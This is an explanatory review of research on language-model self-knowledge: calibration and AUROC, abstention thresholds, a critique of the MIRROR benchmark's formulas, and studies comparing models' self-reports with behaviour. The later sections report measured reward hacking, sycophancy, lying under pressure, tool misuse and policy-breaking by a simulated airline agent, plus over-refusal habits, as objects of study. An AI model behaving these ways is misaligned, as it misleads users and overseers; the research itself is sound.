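# Self-knowledge in language models: whether it transfers across domains and changes behaviour

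## What it means for a model to know itself and to act on it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers train it further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks with tools. Its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones, so a reader who cannot check them has little way to tell them apart. In research on these models, self-knowledge means what a model can report or signal about what it gets right or how it behaves. A model with good self-knowledge could abstain (decline to answer or to attempt a task) where it would probably fail, or it could ask for help. This would reduce confident errors, which are wrong answers a model gives when it could have abstained or asked for help.

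Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models gave accurate probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format and could judge whether their own proposed answers were true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This skill transferred only partly to new kinds of task.

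### Competence and tendencies

Knowledge of competence is a model's knowledge of what it gets right. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested it on 1,140 Python programming tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* For each task, they asked a model for the probability that it would succeed and separately had it attempt the task. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve.

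Knowledge of tendencies concerns how a model behaves, such as whether it gives in to pressure or misuses a tool. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back, for each subject in a large set of exam-style questions. They then asked the model to predict those rates. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, although its measured rates differed between subjects.

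A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without knowing anything specific to itself. If it expects to fail a hard question, it may only have learned which questions are hard for everyone, a doubt that Kadavath and colleagues raised about their own results. Blandfort and Pawar give this doubt some support. They roughly estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's performance across subjects is specific to that model, and the rest is shared with other models. They therefore ask each question about behaviour twice, once about the model itself and once about capable AI agents in general, and count only the difference as self-specific. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) instead compared models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations with other models trained on the same data. The models predicting their own behaviour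 did better.

When a model decides whether to answer a question, the source of its knowledge hardly matters. It should decline a question that every model gets wrong, however it knows this. The comparison with a generic agent matters more when developers want to ask a model about behaviour they have not been able to test.

### New domains, new ways of asking, and action

Good self-knowledge on one test does not show that a model will have it in other settings or act on it. It may fail in another domain, meaning another subject area or type of skill. For example, a model might predict fairly well which trivia questions it will miss but be unable to do so for legal questions. Self-knowledge may also fail when someone asks for it in a different form. Even if it holds up in both cases, it may not change the model's behaviour. Evidence on one of these points does not settle the others, and studies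 can use "generalisation" to refer to different ones.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, test separately whether training a model to judge its own confidence transfers to new domains and to new ways of asking. To test new domains, they train models to state their confidence on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, and then give them medical and legal questions. To test new ways of asking, they train models on one of two tasks and test them on the other. In one task the model gives a numerical confidence for a single answer, and in the other it picks which of two questions it is more likely to get right. If a model uses the same internal estimate for both tasks, training on one should improve its performance on the other.

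Smaller changes in form matter too. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and put more than 75% of their ratings on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. Confidence can also depend on whether a model estimates its chances before it tries a question or judges its answer afterwards. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering.

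Researchers can also test self-knowledge without asking the model to state a number. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of self-knowledge, has models stake points on an answer, skip a question, choose between an easy question and a hard one, or hand the question to a tool or a human reviewer. It also looks for hedging in their ordinary prose. Most of these are choices rather than reports, which makes it harder to separate asking a model about itself from watching what it does. One workable way to separate them is by what the researcher scores. Skipping a question is a measure of self-knowledge when the researcher compares it with the model's error rate, and an action when the researcher counts the errors it prevented.

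### Monitoring and control

Psychologists separated knowing from acting long before language models existed. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) described human memory as working on two levels. On the object level, a person learns or recalls something, while on the meta level, the person keeps a running model of how that is going. Information flows up to the meta level through monitoring and back down through control, which starts, continues or stops an activity. They compared monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

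Nelson and Narens treat monitoring as logically independent of control, because control alone returns no information, just as speaking into a telephone handset tells the speaker nothing. They also describe a mechanism that has all the information but no influence. A language model is in that position when it estimates its chance of being right at 20% and answers anyway. Researchers call it the knowing-doing gap when a model has usable information about itself, or about the right action, and does not act on it.

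It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from poor self-knowledge or from not acting on it. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens report, college students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they recalled only 49% on the test. They may have misjudged their learning, since an item still fresh in short-term memory feels better learned than it is, or they may have lacked the motivation to keep studying until they were sure. People can also misjudge their answers when they reason in a hurry. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, the ease of producing an answer can then create an illusion that it is correct.

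Nelson and Narens liken introspection on such inner states to looking through a telescope. An astronomer may trust the view, while a student of optics examines the instrument to learn where it distorts. Nelson and Narens recommend examining people's reports as the student would, and add that a person may act on a report even when it is distorted. The same caution applies to verbal confidence, the probability of being right that a model states when asked. This number is part of the model's output, so researchers have to establish how it relates to correctness and to the model's decisions.

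Liu and colleagues adopt the loop of monitoring and control as the framework for their survey. For a language model, control can mean abstaining, checking a result, calling a tool or asking a person. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) finds less evidence for control than for monitoring. Control can also be external to the model, as in routing, where a rule determines which work the model does and which goes elsewhere. Most methods that produce a confidence score need an external rule to turn the score into a decision. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes how to avoid this by training the model itself to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt.

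### Calibration and discrimination

A model's monitoring can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how reliably the model gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

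Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five of them right, with the following confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

The model is overconfident at both levels, by 0.15 at the upper level and 0.60 at the lower. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.375, where 0 would be perfect.

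The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, also called AUC. Steyvers and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 1, and the two tie in 8. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 20/25, or 0.80. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, so the model ranks its answers well even though it is overconfident throughout.

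Replacing each stated 0.95 with 0.80 and each stated 0.80 with 0.20 lowers ECE to 0 but leaves AUROC at 0.80, because the order of the answers does not change. A model that stated 0.50 for all ten answers would also have an ECE of 0, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and nobody could use its confidence to choose which answers to check. Someone with a record of past results can correct bad calibration by relabelling, as long as the correction still holds in the next domain, but this kind of relabelling cannot supply missing discrimination.

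AUROC also has a weakness, because it partly reflects how good the model is at the task. Psychologists adjust for this with the M-ratio, which compares how much information a person's confidence carries with how much their task performance would predict. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the same models in opposite orders, so a claim that one model "knows itself better" than another may depend on the measure.

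### When an answer is worth the risk

To judge control, one needs to know what the model ought to have done. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost L points and abstention earn 0. A model whose confidence in its answer is c can then expect the following from answering:

c × 1 − (1 − c) × L

Answering is worthwhile if this is at least 0, the value of abstaining. Multiplying out gives c(1 + L) − L ≥ 0, and therefore

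c ≥ L / (1 + L)

If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer (L = 1), the model should answer when its confidence is 0.50 or more. If the penalty is ten times the reward (L = 10), the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, and a guess is never worse than silence. Most benchmarks grade this way, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such grading teaches models to bluff. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. This is the same rule solved for the penalty, so a target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. Several national exams, including India's JEE, have used similar penalties.

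The ten answers above show two ways a model can fail. The table compares the overconfident model, a calibrated version of it (with confidences of 0.80 and 0.20), and a calibrated model that always answers, regardless of the rule.

| Model | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, follows the rule | 0 (answers all ten) | −6 (answers five) |
| Calibrated, follows the rule | +3 (answers five) | 0 (abstains on all) |
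| Calibrated, always answers | 0 (answers all ten) | −45 (answers all ten) |

The overconfident model applies the rule correctly but fails because its estimates are too high. At L = 10, it answers the five questions it rated at 0.95, gets four right and one wrong, and loses six points. The model that always answers has accurate estimates but fails because it ignores them. At L = 1, the two models behave identically and score the same. They differ only when the penalty is higher, because the overconfident model begins to abstain while the other still answers every question.

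Experiments have found both models that overestimate their abilities and models that don't act on their own estimates. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that a model could do about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, and GPT-4.1, for example, made about zero profit. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found that models hardly ever abstained, even at the highest penalties. On a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67, well below the 0.91 it needed to justify answering, and its decisions matched what its stated confidence justified only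 about a quarter of the time. It was also badly overconfident on those questions.

Each diagnosis assumes that the number a model states is the estimate it acts on. Barkan and colleagues checked this in their own setting and found that stated confidence strongly predicted which jobs a model would take. Wang and colleagues allow that a model may hold an unstated probability that is more consistent with its decision to answer than the number it gives. If so, some of the error attributed to the model's decision rule would come from the model misreporting its estimate.

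## A benchmark across eight domains: does self-knowledge carry over?

Wang's benchmark MIRROR, released in April 2026, tests whether a model's self-knowledge holds in other domains, on tasks that combine two domains, and after feedback. It covers 16 models from eight laboratories, most released in 2024 and 2025. Wang concludes that models know better than chance which domains they are good at, but that this knowledge does not transfer to other domains or to mixed tasks, and barely changes with feedback. The results support part of this conclusion. Several of the formulas behind the main results do not measure what their names suggest, so each conclusion needs to be checked against its formula.

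### Five ways to show confidence

MIRROR has 5,000 questions, 625 in each of eight domains (arithmetic, spatial, temporal, logical, linguistic, social, factual and procedural). Language models wrote them, and Wang kept a question only if at least two of three checking models agreed on the answer. This removes many faulty questions, but probably also some valid, hard ones, where self-knowledge matters most.

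Wang asks the models questions through five channels, each in a fresh conversation. Three of the channels award points, and the last column of the table below shows which choice earns the most points on average.

| Channel | What the model can do | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | Stake 1 to 10 points on its answer | Stake 10 if its chance of being right is above 0.5, otherwise 1 |
| Opting out | Answer for +3 or −1, or skip for +1 | Answer if its chance is above 0.5 |
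| Choice of difficulty | Try a hard question for +5 or −3, or an easy one for +1 or 0 | Take the hard question if its chance there is above about 0.4 to 0.5, depending on the easy one |
| Tool use | Use a calculator or web search, ask an expert, or flag the question for review | No points at stake |
| Ordinary answer | Answer freely, while Wang counts hedges and caveats | No points at stake |

In the betting channel, a bet of w points earns w(2c − 1) on average, where c is the model's chance of being right. This grows with w whenever c is above 0.5, so a model with a 55% chance of being right should bet as much as one with a 95% chance. Wang acknowledges that the rule does not strictly reward honest probabilities, but still calculates calibration error by treating the bet as a probability. A model that bets 10 points on an answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore looks overconfident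 by 0.4, although it has made the best possible bet.

The channels also agree only weakly with one another. Wang compared the confidence signals from every pair of channels for eight models with enough data. The average correlation ranged from 0.356 for DeepSeek-R1 to −0.061 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was below 0.1 for five of the eight. Some of the disagreement is noise, because a skip is a yes-or-no choice and a count of hedges is a crude signal. But a model that looks cautious in one channel may not look cautious in another, so a single channel is a poor measure of what a model knows about itself.

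### The gap between two accuracies

MIRROR's basic measure, the "MIRROR gap", compares how often a model is right when it bets with how often it is right when it answers freely:

gap = average over domains of |accuracy when betting − accuracy when answering freely|

The gap measures how much accuracy depends on the way Wang asks the questions. It is an absolute value, so it is the same whether betting raises or lowers accuracy by a given amount. The formula does not include the size of the bet, so the gap does not measure overconfidence. A model could bet 10 points on every wrong answer and still have a gap of 0.

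Wang's own control experiment supports the same conclusion. Three models answered 200 questions in the betting format, with a neutral confidence rating in place of the bet. Average accuracy was 57% for free answers, 61% in the neutral format and 71% with bets. The models were more accurate when points were at stake, but this effect of prompting doesn't show whether they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

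The "Knowing-Doing Index" uses the gap and the confident failure rate (CFR), which comes from MIRROR's experiment on delegating work. The CFR is the share of task parts in a model's weak domains that the model attempts and gets wrong.

index = gap − (1 − CFR)

The index falls as behaviour improves, yet Wang takes a negative value to mean that a model knows better than it acts, and reports one for 13 of the 16 models. For example, two models could both have a gap of 0.17, about the benchmark average. If the first attempts and fails every task part in its weak domains, its CFR is 1 and its index is +0.17. If the second never makes such an error, its CFR is 0 and its index is −0.83. By Wang's reading, the second model is worse at acting on what it knows.

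The published values show the same reversal. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest index, +0.279, because its CFR is 1. For Llama-3.3-70B, Wang reports an index of +0.049, but the formula gives −0.19 from the reported gap of 0.267 and CFR of 0.547. The index is therefore not evidence of a knowing-doing gap, although such a gap may still exist.

### Transfer to a hidden domain

To test transfer, Wang gave 11 models tasks that draw on a "hidden" domain. A model that is poor at arithmetic, and knows it, should show less confidence on a task about another subject that turns out to need arithmetic. The transfer index compares the model's accuracy in the hidden domain with its confidence on the task:

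transfer index = average over channels of |ρ(accuracy in hidden domain, confidence on task)|

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. The models scored between 0.019 and 0.175, and Wang concludes that self-knowledge does not meaningfully transfer between domains.

Taking absolute values means that chance alone produces a positive score. For n unrelated tasks, the average size of a rank correlation is roughly

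√(2/π) / √(n − 1)

With 150 tasks this is 0.065, and with 40 it is 0.13. The lowest scores are therefore no better than chance. The highest would be hard to explain by chance if each correlation used 150 tasks, but the index doesn't show whether a correlation is positive or negative. A model that bet more on tasks from its weak domains would get the same score as one that sensibly bet less.

A low index is also weak evidence against transfer. Suppose a model's accuracy in the eight domains ranges evenly from 40% to 80%, and it randomly skips tasks at a rate equal to its error rate in the hidden domain. Its skipping reflects its actual accuracy in every domain, but the correlation is only about 0.27 because one choice on one task carries little information. Models show no strong transfer on this test, but the index cannot distinguish weak transfer from none. A signed correlation, compared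 against shuffled tasks, would distinguish them better.

### Tasks that mix two domains

Wang also asked models to predict their success on tasks that combine two domains, such as spatial and temporal reasoning. Their average stated confidence was above 73%, but they got fewer than 54% of the tasks right, so they were overconfident by at least 19 percentage points.

The headline measure is the compositional calibration error. For each mixed task it takes the distance between predicted and actual accuracy, and subtracts the same distance for one of the two domains alone:

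error = average over tasks of (|predicted − actual| on the mixed task − |predicted − actual| in the single domain)

On 112 tasks covering all 28 pairs of domains, the models' errors ranged from 0.434 to 0.758. Every interval excluded zero, which Wang takes to confirm that every model tested was overconfident.

Zero is the wrong comparison if actual accuracy on a single task is simply 0 or 1. A model that forecasts 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecast misses by 0.5 on every task. More generally, if a model is right on a share a of the tasks and always forecasts f, the average distance is

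a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

When a is 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever the forecast, so a calibrated model and a wildly overconfident one get the same score.

The formula still allows a stricter test. For a calibrated model, f equals a and the distance is 2a(1 − a), which never exceeds 0.5. Subtracting the single-domain error can only lower it, so a score clearly above 0.5 must come from poor calibration. Four of the 12 models with published intervals have an interval entirely above 0.5: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral Large and Mixtral 8x22B. For the other eight, comparing confidence directly with accuracy gives better evidence.

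It is unclear whether mixing domains causes the overconfidence. A model that solves 70% of problems in each of two domains will solve only 49% of tasks that need both, if its successes are independent. A model that states 0.73 for such a task may be giving its usual confidence without allowing for the extra step, or it may be just as overconfident about each domain alone.

### Adjustment after feedback

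In another experiment, models received feedback on their answers in one domain and then placed bets in that domain and in an unrelated one. For most models, the average bets in the two domains were nearly equal, and Wang concludes that experience does not update their self-knowledge.

The measure compares bets in two domains after feedback, without accounting for how the model bet in each before. If a model first bet 8 in the related domain and 6 in the other, and feedback lowered the 8 to 6, it would score zero despite having adjusted. A model that became more careful everywhere would also score zero. The result shows that most models ended up betting about the same in both domains, which is consistent with ignoring the feedback. Comparing each domain's bets before and after feedback would show whether they adjusted.

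### Where confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Two findings from these experiments hold up. Models are overconfident on mixed tasks, and the channels agree only weakly with each other. The experiments don't settle whether self-knowledge transfers across domains. Other researchers have asked a simpler question, which is whether a model's confidence works equally well in every domain.

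Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave 33 models up to 1,500 exam-style questions from the benchmark MMLU, divided equally among six groups of subjects. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. On average across models, confidence best distinguished correct from incorrect answers in applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting.

| Subject group | Mean AUROC |
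|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

The applied group came first in all 500 resamplings of the questions, while the middle groups were too close to rank. Easier questions do not explain the applied group's lead, because models were least accurate there (83%) and most accurate in the humanities (92%).

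When Cacioli randomly split the questions into halves, an individual model's pattern of AUROC across the six subject groups in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other, with a median correlation of 0.16. Overall AUROC was much more stable, with a correlation across models of 0.87. The patterns were unstable because the models made too few errors. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and half of the combinations of model and subject group contained 20 wrong answers or fewer. A developer can expect confidence to be less informative in science than in law, but a model's apparent profile across subjects is not a reliable basis for choosing it.

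*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), another study by Cacioli, found a similar weakness using a different measure of confidence. It used the probabilities that four open models assigned to their own words when answering trivia questions. Confidence worked worst in science and technology for all four models, and best in popular culture for three. The questions test recall, so difficult reasoning cannot be the whole reason confidence works poorly in science.

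In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight domains. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, its ability, the effort required and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Which rating best predicted failure seemed to depend on the kind of thinking a task required, but showed no clear relation to subject area. Ability and confidence ratings were more useful for factual recall, and effort ratings were more useful for reasoning. Even with the best rating for each kind of task, failures were easier to predict for recall than for reasoning over several steps.

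This matters for transfer because two tasks in the same subject can differ more than two tasks from different subjects. A model may judge its memory of legal facts and historical facts about equally well, but be much worse at judging its legal arguments. The domain labels in MIRROR and the Atlas would hide that difference. In the Atlas, subjects within a group were no more alike in how well confidence worked than subjects from different groups.

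*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared five models on three sets of questions, ranging from general to specialised knowledge. Accuracy fell as the questions became more specialised, but the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well on all three sets. This need not conflict with the Atlas's results, because differences are less likely to show up across three sets of questions than across 56 subjects.

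Even if a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in every domain, the share of its confident answers that are wrong can vary. Suppose a confidence threshold lets through 80% of the model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones in every domain. Of the answers that pass, 4% are wrong in a domain where the model is 90% accurate, and 27% are wrong in one where it is 50% accurate. A threshold chosen in a familiar domain can therefore let through many more errors in a harder one, even if the model's AUROC is the same in both.

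### A general level of confidence

Some of what carries over may be a tendency to sound confident. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models to answer yes or no to whether they could solve particular problems from six benchmarks. Models that often said yes under one set of conditions tended to do so under others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. The five sets of conditions compared came from only two benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, so some of this consistency is within a benchmark. Still, a model that generally tends to say yes will seem consistent across domains even if it has no self-knowledge in any of them.

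On factual questions, the models also largely agreed about which items were hard, and differed mainly in how hard an item had to be before they predicted failure. To look for knowledge specific to each model, Moran and Whiting compared pairs in which one model predicted it could solve a problem and the other predicted it could not. After adjusting for overall ability, they found that the confident model was barely more likely to succeed. The apparent exception was mathematics, where the reasoning models were solving the problem before predicting whether they could.

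A shared sense of difficulty can still help a model decide when to abstain, but it helps much less in choosing between models. If a legal question is about equally hard for all of them, their confidence will not show which one to trust. Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer some evidence that models' self-ratings reflect more than shared difficulty. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and ratings of effort and ability stayed useful after the researchers controlled for an outside estimate of difficulty. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it may reflect what a model has learned about models of its kind.

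A model can also show self-knowledge in one kind of test but not in another. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions on six kinds of skill, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the six, the models answered each question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. The main measure is how much more often a model withdrew wrong answers than right ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this difference ranged from 8 percentage points in learning to 93 in executive function, which covers skills such as switching between tasks.

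That range is weak evidence of a failure to transfer because it rests on very few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only two of the 88 executive-function questions wrong (97.7% correct). It withdrew both wrong answers, and keeping one would have cut the difference by 50 points. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) later corrected other problems in the same data. In the sixth set of questions, about half of the answers marked wrong were right, and the scoring had counted 71 refusals by DeepSeek-R1 as confident errors.

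After these corrections, how well a model chose which answers to withdraw still did not predict how well its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on MMLU (the correlation across the 20 models was −0.07). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers in the battery, but its stated confidence on MMLU had a respectable AUROC of 0.77. Three of Google's Gemma 3 models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in the battery, but their stated confidence on MMLU was close to useless. Either the change in questions or the change in how the models were asked could be responsible, and the small number of errors in the battery would weaken any correlation. Even so, a developer would be unwise to test a model's self-knowledge in one setting and rely on it in the other.

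### Familiar problems and inflated self-knowledge

A model's view of its own ability may also depend on how familiar a problem looks. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked four models to write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were sure they could solve, and then to confirm it, with 34 problems for each model and field. The researchers made three altered versions of each problem by replacing technical terms with equivalents, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changing the numbers by about 15% and reordering lists. The model then either solved the new version or declared it infeasible.

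Their main measure, MIRAGE, is the share of altered versions that a model called infeasible, averaged over its original problems.

| Field | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Technology | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Engineering | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Medicine | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| All fields | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

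Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had memorised problems and solutions and mistook this for an ability to reason, especially in science and medicine. Three of the four models do have their highest score in science. Medicine does not stand out in the same way, and Mistral Large's lowest score is in medicine.

Memorisation is a plausible cause, but the experiment does not rule out others. Each original problem had passed two checks of the model's confidence, whereas the altered versions had passed none. A model whose judgements were partly random would therefore reject some altered versions without having memorised anything. Asking the model about the original problems again would show how much of the change was random. The alterations may also have made some problems harder or unclear, since people checked only 10% of them. Because MIRAGE does not count correct answers, a high score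 could mean a model was too confident about the original or too cautious about the altered version.

A second measure, SKEW, takes each original and its three altered versions and gives the share of pairs on which the model's verdicts differ. It is 0.67 if the model rejects two altered versions, but 0.5 if it rejects either one or all three, so it cannot distinguish one changed verdict from a complete reversal. The published figures also contain an error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall SKEW is 0.32, which is lower than its score in each of the four fields, even though the fields have equal numbers of problems.

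The experiment does show that these models' judgments of what they can do were unstable when a problem's wording, language and numbers changed together. Their self-knowledge failed to carry over between versions of a task within one domain. All four models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### Larger and newer models

Wang also asked whether larger models know themselves better, using Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, but the MIRROR gap did not change consistently. Moving from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 at 70 billion parameters raised accuracy by 20.2 percentage points for free answers and 21.2 points with bets. The gap grew by the difference between these gains, 0.010. Both ways of asking therefore benefited about equally from a better model, but this does not show whether self-knowledge improved.

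More suitable measures give mixed results. On one set of questions in Cacioli's battery, larger versions of GPT-5.4 were better at withdrawing wrong answers, larger Qwen models were worse, and the Gemma 3 models hardly differed. The largest Qwen model was specialised for coding, so size was not the only difference. In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne tested 12 leading models and 460 people on monitoring uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. Accuracy did not predict performance on these tasks, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors.

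Newer models can look more self-aware because they make fewer mistakes. In the Atlas, AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli found that Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. On the rest, Gemma 4 was almost as confident as Gemma 3 had been. Anthropic's Claude Opus improved in a different way between versions 4.1 and 4.5. The newer version corrected only 35% of such errors, but its average confidence on the rest fell from 89 to 81.

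## What models say they would do, compared with what they do

Developers also want to know how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested, such as whether it will break a company's rules when a customer insists. The easiest method is to ask it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on nine evaluations, including sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They tested six small and mid-sized models and ran three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, making twelve model entries. They conclude that a model's account of itself mostly describes AI assistants in general, with a bias in its own favour. The evidence that these accounts are generic is strong, but the evidence of bias is more mixed.

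### Sycophancy in one model

To test whether Llama-3.3-70B gives in to pushback, as in the earlier example, Blandfort and Pawar gave it 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. After each answer, a user insisted that a different option was correct. If the model got 16 questions right in a subject and then gave up four of those answers, its sycophancy rate there would be 25%.

They then described the situation to the model and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. Llama answered 0% for every subject. In another version, which gave the model a better chance, they showed it the actual questions and the user's pushback, one item at a time, and averaged its predictions within each subject.

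The score is the Pearson correlation r between predicted and measured rates across subjects. It is 1 if the two have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 if they have no linear relation. Predicting the same rate for every subject counts as 0, because it does not show where the behaviour is more common. Llama scored 0.20 when it could see the exact items. Using the other models' average sycophancy rate in each subject as the prediction, without asking Llama anything, scored 0.37.

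Correlation, like AUROC, is unaffected by the overall level of the predictions, so predictions that are all 30 points too low can still score 1. Blandfort and Pawar therefore measure errors in level separately. They also allow for noise in the measured rates. A rate of 25% based on 16 answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even a perfect predictor would score below 1.

### The model itself and AI in general

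The researchers repeated this for every model and evaluation. They measured rates under different conditions, such as subjects or types of task. They wrote down their main claims, then scored the predictions on conditions they had not used to choose their prompts.

| Source of the prediction | Mean r |
|---|---|
| The model's report on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction for itself, given the exact items | 0.24 |
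| The model's prediction for capable AI agents in general, given the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions for themselves, given the same items and averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

As the last three rows show, the models' answers were no worse when the researchers asked the same questions about AI agents in general, so 0.24 is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The 95% interval for the advantage of asking about the model itself runs from −0.10 to 0.03, so any real advantage is probably small.

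A model might answer the general question by imagining what it would do itself. Both answers would then draw on self-knowledge, and comparing them would not reveal it. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's predictions about itself against the behaviour of every model. Predictions based on self-knowledge should best fit the model that made them. The predictions had a mean correlation of 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

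Models also showed no advantage in predicting their own behaviour from records of it. When they saw their measured rates in other conditions, their predictions scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 when it predicted their behaviour from the same records. Claude may be better at reading such data. In a further check, six smaller models each read the records of all six and predicted their own behaviour about as well as the others' (0.24 and 0.25).

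The score of 0.35 for other models' answers needs more care, because it comes from averaging ten or eleven models, and averaging cancels out individual errors. If k predictions each have a correlation of r with the target and ρ with one another, the correlation of their average with the target is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

If ten predictions each correlated 0.25 with a model's behaviour and 0.5 with one another, their average would correlate 0.34 with that behaviour. The other models' combined lead over the model's own 0.24 therefore does not show that any single one of them predicts its behaviour better. Using other models' measured behaviour gives 0.53, but someone must first test those models in the same situations, and a developer who can do that can often test the model in question too.

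### How much there was to know

A model can only show self-knowledge where its behaviour differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, about 44% of the variation is specific to the model. This share is an upper limit on what the model could report, and it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

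The share was lowest for accuracy, at the 4% mentioned earlier, and next lowest for reward hacking, at about 10%. In reward hacking, a model picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points. Models had little to know about themselves in these two cases, so failing to find self-knowledge is weak evidence that they lack it. They had much more to know on DiscrimEval, which measures how an applicant's demographic details affect decisions about loans, jobs and parole. The share there was about 76%, yet questions about the model itself scored 0.26, the same as questions about AI in general.

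The share was highest, at about 97%, in a test where the model acts as an airline's customer service agent and customers press it to break the airline's policy. In this test, the models' predictions for themselves scored 0.11 and their general predictions scored −0.09. For how often the agent handed the customer to a human, the scores were 0.22 and 0.02. These differences could reflect some self-knowledge, but both pairs of scores come from the same conversations and use only seven conditions per model, so few that chance can easily move one model's correlation by 0.4. The models also saw only the start of each task, so they had to forecast a long conversation as well as their own tendencies.

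*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares models with one another, which is another way to remove the benefit of general knowledge. If every model described a typical assistant, their answers would not show which was more cautious or long-winded. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies for the same traits.

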